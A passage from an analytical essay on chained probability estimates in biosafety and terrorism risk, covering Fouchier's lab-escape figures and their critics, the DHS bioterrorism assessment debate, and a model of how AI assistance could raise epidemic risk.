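The factor of 0.01 for reduced shedding has a similar problem. It applies only to workers who became infected despite the vaccine and the drug, and these will often be people for whom one or both worked badly, so an average over everyone who receives them is the wrong input for this step. Even for patients treated in time, Lipsitch and Inglesby expected infectiousness to fall by a factor of five to eight, not 100.

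Their most damaging point is that the drug and the quarantine only help if somebody notices that a worker may have been exposed. In a simulation they cite, the chance that an infection escaped detection was roughly 5% to 15%. Several precautions can also fail together, as they did in three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In each case, staff carried dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory, wrongly believing it was harmless. One sample contained anthrax bacteria, one Ebola virus and one a dangerous bird flu strain. The people who then handled it were outside the sealed cabinets, and nobody had reason to vaccinate, monitor or quarantine them.

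### One unnoticed exposure in ten

An invented example, which comes from neither side of the dispute, shows how much detection can matter. Suppose that one exposure in ten goes unnoticed. These workers get neither the drug nor quarantine, so both factors are 1 for them. For the other nine in ten, the factors are Fouchier's 0.2 and 0.01, which multiply to 0.002. The average over all exposures is

0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.102

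An analyst who knew about the unnoticed exposures could still get this wrong by averaging each factor separately. The drug's average factor is 0.28 and the quarantine's is 0.109, and their product is too low:

| Calculation | Joint factor |
|---|---|
| All exposures noticed, as in Fouchier's chain | 0.002 |
| Each factor averaged separately, then multiplied | 0.031 |
| Both factors averaged together | 0.102 |

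Multiplying the separate averages gives the wrong result because the drug prevents most infections from noticed exposures. Unnoticed exposures make up 10% of all exposures but cause 36% of the remaining infections. The correct factor for quarantine, given that a worker is infected, is therefore about 0.36 instead of 0.109.

Unnoticed exposures account for 98% of the remaining risk, so reducing them would improve safety more than strengthening quarantine. Making quarantine ten times as effective would lower the joint factor only from 0.102 to 0.100, while halving the share of unnoticed exposures would lower it to 0.052.

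This correction raises Fouchier's figure about 50-fold, to one event in roughly 650 million years, which is still very reassuring. But workers who miss the drug also shed more virus. If vaccination alone reduces their infectiousness by 40%, as Lipsitch and Inglesby tentatively estimate, the figure becomes one in about 11 million years. An accident like those at the CDC would also bypass nearly all the precautions. If such accidents infected somebody only once in 100,000 years, with a 30% chance of onward transmission, they would cause one event in about 330,000 years, which is 100,000 times as often as Fouchier's upper figure implies. These numbers are not serious estimates of the risk, but they show that the figure of 33 billion years depends on the precautions never failing together. The chance of a mistake in an argument of this kind may well exceed the tiny probability it produces.

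### Thirty laboratories or a handful

In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculated the chance of at least one escaped infection among 30 laboratories over ten years. The chance is 45% if the infection rate is 0.2%, as in the accident reports, and 0.03% if it is one in a million, Fouchier's rate for his whole laboratory. Klotz assumed that an escaped infection would have a 10% chance of causing a pandemic, and that a pandemic would kill 140 million people. Even at Fouchier's infection rate, the expected toll is 4,200 deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year. Klotz observed that no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 14 people a year.

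In this calculation, Klotz accepts the first half of Fouchier's chain but rejects the second. If Klotz had also used Fouchier's highest value for onward transmission, 3 in 100,000, the result would have been about one death per laboratory every 240 years. The conclusion depends on whether quarantine and reduced shedding work as Fouchier assumed, which Klotz did not examine.

Fouchier, in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, objected that Klotz gave no reason for the 10%. He also wrote that only just over a handful of laboratories did such work, all with rigorous precautions, and that 140 million deaths would far exceed the documented pandemics of the past. The last objection is weak because the 1918 pandemic killed tens of millions of people in a much smaller population. Fouchier conceded three of Lipsitch and Inglesby's points: that his factor of ten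 for better containment was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the bird flu strains under study, and that biosafety measures could not stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the laboratory.

Fouchier did not accept that the CDC incidents were relevant, because they had not infected anyone. The critics thought the incidents showed that the procedures he relied on can fail. They are right that an incident without an infection is still evidence about whether precautions fail together, though it is weak evidence of how often anyone gets infected. Rozell, who reviewed the exchange from outside, concluded that the two sides disagreed about what counts as evidence as well as about method. In *Detailed response to Fouchier's criticism of my mBio comments*, Klotz (2015) complained that Fouchier had never addressed the calculation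 of deaths, but Fouchier had disputed two of its inputs.

Rozell doubted that another quantitative assessment would settle the matter and favoured experiments that are safer by design, such as those using less dangerous viruses. This approach is especially useful when precautions depend on one another, because a virus that cannot spread between people stays safe even if nobody notices an accident.

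### From 70% to 0.11%

An official assessment in the United States raised similar problems. The Department of Homeland Security planned to build the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, to study foot-and-mouth and other dangerous animal diseases. According to the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, the country had been free of foot-and-mouth disease since 1929, and about 10% of its cattle lived within 200 miles of the site. Congress withheld construction money until the department had assessed the risk and the council had reviewed the assessment.

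In 2010 the National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* reported that the department's figures implied a nearly 70% chance that a release would cause an infection outside the laboratory during the facility's 50-year life. The department's revised assessment covered 142 kinds of event and put the chance of a release over 50 years at 0.11%. The estimated yearly frequency fell from about one in 42 to one in 46,000, a factor of roughly 1,100.

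The fall is even larger when earthquakes and tornadoes are excluded. They accounted for most of the 0.11%, whereas the 70% came from two everyday scenarios, a contaminated object leaving the building and a worker without respiratory protection. A vice president of Kansas State University told KBIA (2012) that the risk without earthquakes and tornadoes was 0.008%. So the estimated risk from everyday operations had fallen by a factor of around 15,000 in two years.

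Part of the reduction in estimated risk could be real, because the building's design had improved and the National Research Council thought the new plans sound. But the council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) concluded that questionable assumptions had made the result artificially low. The department had treated all events as independent, which could seriously underestimate the total risk and rank its causes in the wrong order. It had also used very low rates of human error. For at least one pathway, it assumed, with little justification, that staff would make several times fewer errors than similarly skilled workers in similar facilities.

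The reviewers added that several inputs the department called conservative were too optimistic. Four inputs that are each ten times too low make the product 10,000 times too low. This is the same shared error as in the correlated judgements above. An assessor who wants a building approved, or who trusts its designers, may be too optimistic at every step.

The errors did not all bias the estimate in the same direction. The council thought the department had overestimated the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes, partly by ignoring how strong the building would be. The council had no mandate to produce its own estimate, so its review shows that 0.11% was unreliable but not what the right figure was. The missing dependence between human errors was an old problem by then. Hamza notes in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* that the 1975 reactor study WASH-1400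 did not assume such errors were independent.

### Putting the shared cause into the model

The simplest remedy for events that share a cause is to make the cause its own step, often called a common-cause node. In the laboratory example, the analyst adds the question "Does anyone notice the exposure?" before treatment and quarantine. The event tree forks there, and the later steps have separate probabilities on each branch. This gives 0.102 directly. The analyst needs the share of exposures that go unnoticed and the effect of each precaution whether or not the exposure is noticed.

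Engineers can often estimate the effect of shared causes on equipment failures without modelling each cause. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, describe a widely used method based on the observed ratio between independent and common-cause failures. The method requires a long record of failures that shows which ones happened together. The nuclear industry has such a record because Idaho National Laboratory collects data on common-cause failures, power losses and fires at US reactors for the nuclear regulator, as St. Germain explains.

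Biological laboratories have much less data on precautions failing together. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite a review that found no direct cause for most laboratory infections, so even a complete list of infections would not show which precautions had failed together. Laboratories would have to test their workers' blood regularly to measure the share of exposures that go unnoticed, and many high-containment laboratories do not. There is almost no such data for terrorist plots.

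A Bayesian network can handle several shared causes at once. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain event, with arrows from the events that affect its probability. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of outcomes of those events. For the groups described earlier, one node represents competence, with arrows to each of the four steps. The network needs nine numbers: the share of competent groups, and two probabilities for each step. When a group passes the first step, the probability that the group is competent rises from 10% to 55%, and when it passes the second, to 93%. The network calculates the right conditional probabilities from these inputs, so experts don't have to work them out in their heads.

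However, the tables grow quickly as causes are added. An event with five possible causes, each present or absent, needs 32 probabilities. If experts must supply them all, many will be guesses about combinations that nobody has seen, and the experts may make the same error throughout the table. A small network with one or two important shared causes is usually more useful than a complete one.

### Modelling shared errors

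Neither remedy helps with an error shared by all the judgements, unless the analyst adds a node for that error. Analysts more often use a copula, a function that links several distributions without changing any of them. In each round of a Monte Carlo simulation, the computer draws four correlated percentiles, such as the 80th, 65th, 90th and 70th, and looks up the matching value in each step's distribution. The correlated results for the running example use the normal copula, the most common kind.

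The choice of copula can matter as much as the correlation. Suppose there is an even chance that the four errors are identical and an even chance that they are unrelated. The correlation between any two is again 0.5, and each step keeps its original range, but the expected frequency is about 16 in 10,000 instead of 9 because the errors reach their extremes together more often. To choose between the two versions, the analyst would have to know how often experts' worst errors coincide, and such errors are rare by definition.

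The correlation between experts' errors is hard to measure because few fields have even ten pairs of similar steps that experts have judged and whose true probabilities later became known. If a field had ten such pairs and the errors in them had a correlation of 0.5, the 90% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.8, which corresponds to expected frequencies from about 2 to 20 in 10,000.

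An analyst without data can ask the experts, "If the true chance at the first step turned out to be 0.3, the top of your range, what chance would you give the second step?" In the running example, an expert who stays at 0.1 considers the errors unrelated. An answer of 0.17 implies a correlation of 0.5, and an answer of 0.3 implies a correlation of 1. Experts often judge dependence poorly, so the analyst should treat the answer as a rough guide and calculate the result for several correlations. Using a separate panel for each step can reduce shared errors, though panels that have read the same papers will still share some of them.

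## Attackers who learn and choose

Attackers can respond to a risk analysis, unlike shared causes such as floods or unnoticed exposures. They can study defences, compare plans and wait for a good moment, and some may read the defender's own estimates. The probabilities in a chained estimate of deliberate harm therefore depend partly on decisions that attackers have not yet made and may base on information the analyst lacks.

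### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Analysts of terrorism often use a short chained estimate:

risk = P(attack) × P(success given attack) × consequence

Analysts can estimate the expected loss from terrorism by multiplying three factors, called threat, vulnerability and consequence. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, consider the result a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. As an invented example, a 2% chance of an attack per year (threat), a 25% chance that it succeeds (vulnerability) and 1,000 deaths if it does (consequence) give an expected toll of five deaths a year.

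The attacker's choices affect all three factors. Suppose a new defence lowers the chance of success from 25% to 2.5%. If nothing else changes, the expected toll falls from 5 deaths to 0.5. But the attackers may switch to an unprotected plan with a 15% chance of success and the same number of deaths, which makes the expected toll 3, or they may give up, which makes it zero. An analyst who holds the probability of attack constant will miss both responses. Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism has this limitation too, because it fixes the share of attempts that use each route. Anything that makes an attack easier, including help from an AI system, may also attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

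The chance of success also depends on when the attacker acts. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker whose chance of success changes from day to day and who strikes only when it reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose the chance on any given day is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An attacker with a threshold of 0.5 waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time, while one with a threshold of 0.9 waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. A specialist who pictures a typical day will answer 50%, which is too low for both. The chain rule still holds with 75% or 95% as the conditional probability of success, but nobody can supply the right figure without judging how patient the attacker is.

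### Estimates that defeat or fulfil themselves

Brown and Cox also show how an estimate can change the risk it describes. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they are probably too difficult, and so chooses the third. The two attacks that the experts considered most likely now have a probability of zero.

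Another attacker may have no idea which attack would work and so attempt the one that the defender's analysis rates most likely to succeed. The ranking is then self-fulfilling, and a random ranking would have predicted the attacker's choice just as accurately.

Both examples require the attacker to know the ranking and to react to it in a particular way. Governments usually keep such rankings secret, which limits the problem, but they cannot hide every defence they build based on them.

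### What the attacker can find out

Secrecy does not help in Brown and Cox's main example, in which an attacker can afford only one of two plans. Both sides initially believe that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%. Without any defense, a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget defending against one plan, which would lower that plan's death toll to 100,000, or split the budget, which would lower the toll of either plan to 200,000. The attacker cares only about whether the attack succeeds, not how many people it kills.

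A conventional analyst would predict that the attacker will choose B, since 60% is more than 30%, and would protect only against B. But suppose the attacker can first find out whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that the answer is yes, and the attacker then carries out B. Otherwise the attacker falls back on A, which has a 30% chance. Without any defence, the expected toll is

(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 1,000,000 = 720,000 deaths

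Protecting only against B saves 0.6 × 900,000, or 540,000 expected lives. Splitting the budget saves 0.72 × 800,000, or 576,000.

The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, even though the initial probabilities are the same in every case. Here are the expected deaths for three possibilities:

| What the attacker can learn in advance | Deaths if the defender protects only against B | Deaths if the defender splits the budget |
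|---|---|---|
| Nothing that would change the choice | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both plans would work and calls off the attack if neither would. The chance of an attack falls to 72%, but every attack succeeds. Without any defence, the expected toll would be 720,000, compared with 600,000 if the attacker could learn nothing. Better-informed attackers are therefore more dangerous in this example, although Brown and Cox write that the defender's risk is lowest in this case because an attack is no longer certain.

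### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006, after a presidential directive called for one every two years to guide biodefence spending. It ranked 28 biological agents by the number of deaths expected from their use in an attack. The National Research Council reviewed the method at DHS's request and published its findings in 2008 as *A Call for Change*.

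According to the National Research Council chapter *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, DHS took its method from reactor safety studies. It built an event tree with 17 stages, starting with how often terrorists begin an attack. Later stages covered which target and agent they chose and how they would acquire, produce and transport the agent. The authorities had a chance to stop the plot at four stages. In principle the tree had about a billion paths, but many ended early, and the largest tree for a single agent had 192,928 scenarios.

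Experts supplied thousands of probabilities for the branches. For each branch, a group agreed on an expected probability, apparently with a range, and the analysts turned this into a distribution. A Monte Carlo simulation then calculated the whole tree 500 times. The council understood that most of the experts worked for Battelle, the contractor that built the model, but DHS says intelligence analysts supplied the probabilities of terrorists' choices.

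The experts assigned a probability to a terrorist's decision as they would to a technical failure. Their judgements put the chance that terrorists would choose one of the three likeliest agents at 80%, which must have greatly influenced the final ranking. These probabilities were also fixed, so if researchers discovered that an agent was far deadlier than anyone had thought, the estimated damage would rise but the chance of terrorists choosing it would not.

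### What the reviewers found

The National Research Council concluded that the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input", meaning that analysts should work out what an intelligent attacker would do, given the attacker's aims and the defences in place. This can greatly change the estimated death toll. Suppose terrorists have ten plans that are equally likely to succeed, of which nine would kill 100 people and one would kill 10,000. If they choose at random, a successful attack kills 1,090 people on average. If they know which plan is deadliest and want to kill as many people as possible, a successful attack kills 10,000.

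Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), who had all served on the council's committee, added a weaker objection in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. They argued that multiplying a small probability at every stage made each threat look negligible. Before September 2001, they wrote, experts would have given small probabilities to terrorists choosing the World Trade Center as a target and planes as the weapon, and the product would have made the risk look insignificant. A typical scenario in the DHS tree did have a probability of around one in 10 billion, even assuming that terrorists used the agent it involved. But any fully specified scenario is improbable when there are so many of them. If an attack were certain and could follow a billion equally likely paths, each path would have a probability of one in a billion. The estimated risk is too low only if the sum over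 all paths is too low.

The council also found mathematical errors, including one in the formula for repeated attacks. If a group has succeeded once and each further attack has a 90% chance of escaping the authorities, the group should average 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 successful attacks. The original formula gave 1.25, and a corrected version that the committee received later gave 91.

In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) accepted this as the only real mistake and said that it had not affected the results. The assessment reported each agent's share of the total risk, so an error that multiplied every agent's risk by the same factor cancelled out. This is a fair defence of the ranking, but it also illustrates the council's complaint about reporting only relative risks. If a new alarm system cut the deaths from every agent by two thirds, none of the published shares would change. DHS answered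 that the White House officials who used the assessment had wanted relative risks.

The council recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the assessment's faults. DHS considered this unjustified, especially because the same committee's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete".

### The department's defence

DHS argued that its experts had already allowed for intelligent attackers. Before giving their probabilities, the intelligence analysts had discussed what terrorists want and how they make decisions. This may well be true, but a reader can't tell from a single probability whether the expert considered how terrorists would respond to a new defence.

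DHS had a stronger argument against the council's proposed alternatives, in which terrorists choose whatever does the most damage. Biological attacks involve many steps whose effects are hard to predict, and DHS admitted that even the US government's sophisticated models could not always predict them. Terrorists would act on the damage they expected to cause, and there was hardly any data on what they expected. DHS also reported that a simpler parallel analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities. But both analyses came from the same programme, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent check would be.

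In *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008), DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations. It continued to produce risk assessments, but they had a limited effect on its planning. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported in *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) that DHS had spent at least $70 million since 2004 on more than 20 assessments of these risks but had used them directly in only 2 of 12 response plans.

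### Can analysts allow for what attackers know?

Ezell and colleagues defended the department's position in 2010, and Gerald Brown and Tony Cox answered them the following year. Neither Ezell's group nor Brown was neutral. Steven Bennett had managed the assessment at DHS, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt had contributed a supporting note to the department's reply, and Brown had served on the council's committee.

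Ezell and colleagues argued that every probability is conditional on what the judge knows at the time. Analysts can start from the existing defences and from what intelligence agencies know about terrorists' aims and abilities, and revise their estimates when the defences change. They saw "no fundamental difference" between this and estimating the probability of a natural disaster or a mechanical failure.

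Ezell and colleagues acknowledged that intelligence is incomplete, but said governments already rely on it, often in vaguer forms. In 1951 a US intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". When one of its authors later asked the others what they had meant, their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance. Numbers would have exposed this disagreement. Ezell and colleagues also conceded that experts find it much easier to say which of two attacks is more likely than to give the probability of either. That may be enough to rank threats, but estimating frequency by multiplying step probabilities requires the probabilities themselves.

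Brown and Cox replied with an invented record of past attacks, of two types. The defender sees only the totals, but the attackers also know which of their members took part:

| Attackers | Successes, type X | Successes, type Y |
|---|---|---|
| Elite members | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary members | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

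Type Y works better for both groups, but its overall success rate is lower, only because ordinary members carried out nearly all the type Y attacks. A defender who relied on the totals would conclude that type X is four times as likely to succeed and would strengthen the defences against it. If those defences made everyone who had used type X switch to type Y, the same 1,100 attacks would produce about 919 successes instead of 505.

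Ezell and Collins (2011), in *Letter to the Editor*, objected that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they lack.

This is true of the knowledge itself, but analysts can still estimate how likely an attacker is to have it. In the two-plan example, let r be the probability that the attacker can find out whether B will work. The expected deaths are

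protecting only against B: 60,000 + 120,000r

splitting the budget: 120,000 + 24,000r

The two are equal when r is 0.625, so the defender should split the budget if r is higher. An analyst can add this question to an ordinary event tree, which supports Ezell and colleagues. Brown and Cox agree that this is possible. Their criticism applies when an analyst asks only for the probability of each attack and nobody considers what the attacker might learn first.

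Ezell and Collins also complained that toy examples do not show that the proposed methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is true, but a counterexample does not show how often the formula leads to bad decisions in practice.

The evidence on whether experts can predict attackers' behaviour is mostly indirect. Brown and Cox cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political forecasts as evidence that experts do slightly worse than random guessing. That is too pessimistic as a general rule, because superforecasters did well in later tournaments. Brown and Cox also discuss a US military project that aimed to predict international crises with 80% accuracy. An evaluation found that simple models could nearly reach this target, largely by predicting that existing conditions would continue, but models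 that relied only on past conditions would miss every new conflict.

### Letting the model choose the attack

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes three alternatives to a pure event tree. The simplest is a decision tree from the terrorists' point of view. Chance events, such as whether production fails, keep their probabilities. Wherever the terrorists have a choice, though, the analyst assumes they take the branch with the highest expected damage.

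In the next alternative, the defender invests in visible defences, the attacker observes them and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with the resources already in place. A computer searches for the investments that minimise the damage from the attacker's best response. The last alternative, a game-theoretic model, allows for uncertainty about the damage. The computer solves the game many times with randomly drawn values and records how often each choice is best.

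These models need to specify the attacker's goal, as the two-plan example shows. Suppose the attacker can see the defences, cannot research the plans, and now wants to kill as many people as possible. If the defender protects only against B, the attacker switches to A, for an expected toll of 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 300,000. If the defender splits the budget, the attacker does best with B, for an expected toll of 0.6 × 200,000 = 120,000. Splitting is now better, even though the attacker learns nothing about whether either plan will work. An attacker who only wanted to succeed would choose B regardless, and protecting only against B would keep the expected toll at 60,000.

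The analyst still has to judge what the attacker wants. The council assumed that terrorists want to maximise the harm that the defender wants to minimise, and noted that the defender will do better than the model predicts if the terrorists have some other aim. This is correct for any given defence, but the defence chosen under that assumption may not be the best one against attackers with a different aim. If the attacker only wants to succeed, splitting the budget raises the expected toll from 60,000 to 120,000. The models also require estimates of the attacker's resources, the chance that each technical step works, and the damage from every combination of attack and defence, and experts would have to supply many of these numbers.

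The council also recommended exercises in which people play the terrorists and try to defeat the defences. These can reveal plans the analysts have missed, but do not by themselves show which defences are worth paying for.

### Choosing without a single probability

Brown and Cox prefer a robust choice, which does not require a single probability for each attack. The defender lists every set of attack probabilities consistent with what is known, and chooses the defence whose worst expected result is least bad. In the earlier table, the chance that the attacker chooses A is 0, 0.4 or 0.3, depending on what the attacker can learn. The worst result is 342,000 deaths if the defender protects only against B and 144,000 if they split the budget, so the robust choice is to split.

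The defender can choose to split the budget without knowing how likely the attacker is to do research, but if the attacker can't learn anything useful, splitting leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than protecting only against B. The result also depends on which possibilities the defender includes. If the defender rules out research, only the first row of the table remains, and protecting only against B becomes the better choice. If the defender includes every attack that anyone can imagine, the least plausible one may determine the whole budget. All three rows still rely on the original estimates of 30% and 60%.

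Brown and Cox also recommend spending more on resilience, such as power grids that keep working after damage of any kind. The benefit of such measures depends less on predicting which attack will come.

These methods can improve decisions about defences, but they don't estimate how often anyone will attack. The council advised DHS to drop the stage of its tree on attack frequency, partly because one attack would change all the later probabilities. An analyst who needs an expected frequency still has to ask experts how many attempts to expect each year. Since attackers respond to defences, the experts should answer separately for each set of defences being considered.

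## AI-enabled biological attack: one model worked through

AI companies test whether their models can help people with dangerous biological work, but the test scores don't measure risk. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a chained estimate to convert a score into a risk. Luca Righetti, who works at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, asked how much more likely an epidemic would become if AI enabled ten more in every hundred science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza.

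The model covers only attacks by one to five people who take no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti multiplies six factors:

people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × escalation × deaths

Laboratory success is the chance that someone with enough money and equipment could make a known virus if nobody interfered. Operational success is the chance that the same person would also manage practical problems, such as avoiding the police. Intent is the share of people who would put at least a month of effort into such an attack in a given year, and escalation is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic.

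The first four factors differ between three groups. These are the central values without advanced AI, multiplied by hand:

| Group | People | Laboratory success | Operational success | People who could do it | Intent, per million a year | Attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 65% | 19,500 | 0.3 | 0.0059 |
| Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 1% | 26% | 52,000 | 0.03 | 0.0016 |
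| Other people with enough money | 200 million | 0.05% | 26% | 26,000 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| Total | | | | 97,500 | | 0.0077 |

If each attack has a 20% chance of escalating into an epidemic, 0.0077 attacks a year lead to 0.0015 epidemics a year, or an annual chance of 0.15%. Righetti's Monte Carlo simulation gives the same median, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. The biologists make up less than a thousandth of the people in the table but account for about three-quarters of the attacks.

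### Data, borrowed cases and judgement

The six values rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Factor | Main basis | Righetti's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People | Data on degrees and wealth, scaled up from the United States | High |
| Laboratory success | Judgement, with a survey and some analogies | Low |
| Operational success | Reference classes from other crimes, adjusted by judgement | Medium |
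| Intent | Reference classes that disagree, then judgement | Low |
| Escalation | Judgement, partly from private conversations | Low |
| Deaths | Reference class of natural epidemics | High |

The number of people is the easiest input to check. About 2,600 people a year earn a relevant PhD in the United States. Righetti multiplies this by 16 to count 16 years of graduates, by 0.6 for the share who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. This gives about 87,000, which Righetti raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private data.

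Experts disagree much more about laboratory success. Some whom Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could learn from online material. The only published estimate was a 55% to 75% chance of success for skilled individuals and 0% to 5% for novices. Survey answers implied about 11% for the PhDs and 1% for the graduates, and Righetti settled on 20% and 1%. The answers also implied that 63% of the graduates' successes would come from the few who kept trying for at least a year. An AI system would therefore have to speed up beginners greatly in the first three to six months, before most give up.

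To estimate the chance of operational success, Righetti looked at other crimes. In a database of attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, 10 of 48 individuals who sought biological agents succeeded. Two of 32 plots against US presidents injured the target, while 18 of 23 elaborate heists worked. These cases suggested a success rate of about 20% for people in general. The rate should be higher among people skilled enough to have made a virus, but it is unclear how much higher. Righetti's main tables use 26% for people without a PhD, a summary table uses 33%, and the text gives 50%. The tables also label this row as the share who would still be caught, although the calculation treats it as the share who succeed.

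The probability of escalation is the product of three judgements: a 40% chance that any known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker would choose such a design, and an 80% chance that the outbreak would then grow. The product is 16%, which Righetti rounds to 20%. Much of the reasoning is unpublished, for the good reason that it could help an attacker, so outsiders can't check the number.

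The estimated number of deaths is based on natural epidemics, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million and an average of about 2.5 million. The average depends heavily on the worst cases. Most of the sources that Righetti compared implied averages between 1 million and 4.5 million, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowered these to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

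### How many people would try

Intent is the weakest input. Righetti collected these estimates of how many people would try each year:

| Source | Per million people a year |
|---|---|
| People with extreme beliefs, times the share who act on such beliefs | More than 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Past attempts to obtain unconventional weapons | About 0.01 |
| Plots to assassinate US presidents | About 0.1 |
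| Survey answers about graduates | Less than 0.01 to 100 |
| Survey answers about PhDs in laboratory biology | Less than 1 to 100 |

The main text seems to get the assassination rate wrong. It gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. But the 32 plots cover the whole period since the Second World War, when the country had about 175 million adults on average. That makes around 14 billion person-years, or one plot per 400 million, which is the correct figure given in Righetti's appendix. The rate is therefore about 0.0025 per million, 30 to 40 times lower than in the main text.

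The appendix also gives a lower overall estimate. It gives a one-in-a-billion chance per year that a given person without specialist training would seriously attempt such an attack, with a 90% range from one in 5 billion to one in 50 million. The model's value for graduates, 0.03 per million (one in 33 million), is above that range. If every intent value in the model were 30 times lower, the chance of an epidemic would be 0.005% a year, or one in 20,000.

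The survey's central answers, by contrast, were roughly one in 100,000 for PhDs and one in 10 million for people with less training. With these values and no other changes, the model gives about 4% a year. Two sets of intent values from the same document therefore produce results that differ by a factor of about 800. Righetti treated the survey as an upper limit because some answers looked like misreadings of the question.

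Public records don't settle the matter, because they may miss most attempts. Only about eight incidents involving the poison ricin have become public in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people with such intentions was above ten a year. Intelligence agencies and AI companies may know more. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases don't show that anyone had put in a month of effort, and nobody can turn them into a rate without knowing how many similar users went unnoticed.

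### From 0.15% to 1%

In the main AI scenario, an AI system passes two tests. In the first, a trial finds that the share of graduates who can make a virus within three months is ten percentage points higher with the system's help. In the second, judges appointed by the US national security community rate the attack plans that graduates write with its help as satisfactory. Righetti estimates the risk without any added safeguards.

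The median chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0% a year, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%. Multiplying the central values by hand again gives nearly the same result, and shows where the rise comes from:

| Change, added to those above it | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.15% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Other people's rises from 0.05% to 1% | 0.56% |
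| PhDs' rises from 20% to 40% | 0.68% |
| Intent doubles among everyone without a PhD | 1.13% |

Only the first change, which triples the risk, follows from the trial. The other three are assumptions, and they bring the total increase to about sevenfold. Doubling intent accounts for nearly half of the increase. Righetti reasons that more people may try if they know AI makes success more likely. This is plausible, but no data support a factor of two rather than 1.2 or ten. Without AI, the same doubling would add only 0.04 percentage points, because so few people without a PhD could succeed.

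Passing the second test does not change any of the numbers. Righetti assumes that AI would help people with practical obstacles, but that this effect would be cancelled out because the additional people able to make a virus would be less capable than those who could make one without help. If the probability of operational success for people without a PhD were 50%, as the text says, the baseline would be 0.19% and the AI scenario 2.0%.

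According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the risk depends on which people the tools help most. Righetti assumes that PhDs are ten times as likely as graduates to attempt an attack, partly because they know more about the option and have a better chance of success. Four reviewers of the model thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become violent extremists, and two thought the opposite. If everyone had the graduates' rate of 0.03 per million, the baseline would fall to 0.06%. The AI scenario would then be 0.68% without doubling intent, a nearly twelvefold rise. With Righetti's values and no doubling, the rise is only about four and a half times. Assuming a higher rate of intent among specialists therefore raises the baseline and reduces the proportional increase from AI.

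In a further scenario, AI also helps to identify a new virus that most judges on a panel consider comparable to COVID-19. Righetti raises the chance of escalation to 30% and the average deaths to 10 million. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3%, but the median deaths reach 52,000 a year. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, writes that scientists have since used AI to produce novel viruses, and argues for layers of defence before such methods improve. This work makes the scenario more credible but does not show that it has arrived, because a new virus meets the threshold only if it could also spread among people.

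### Medians presented as expected deaths

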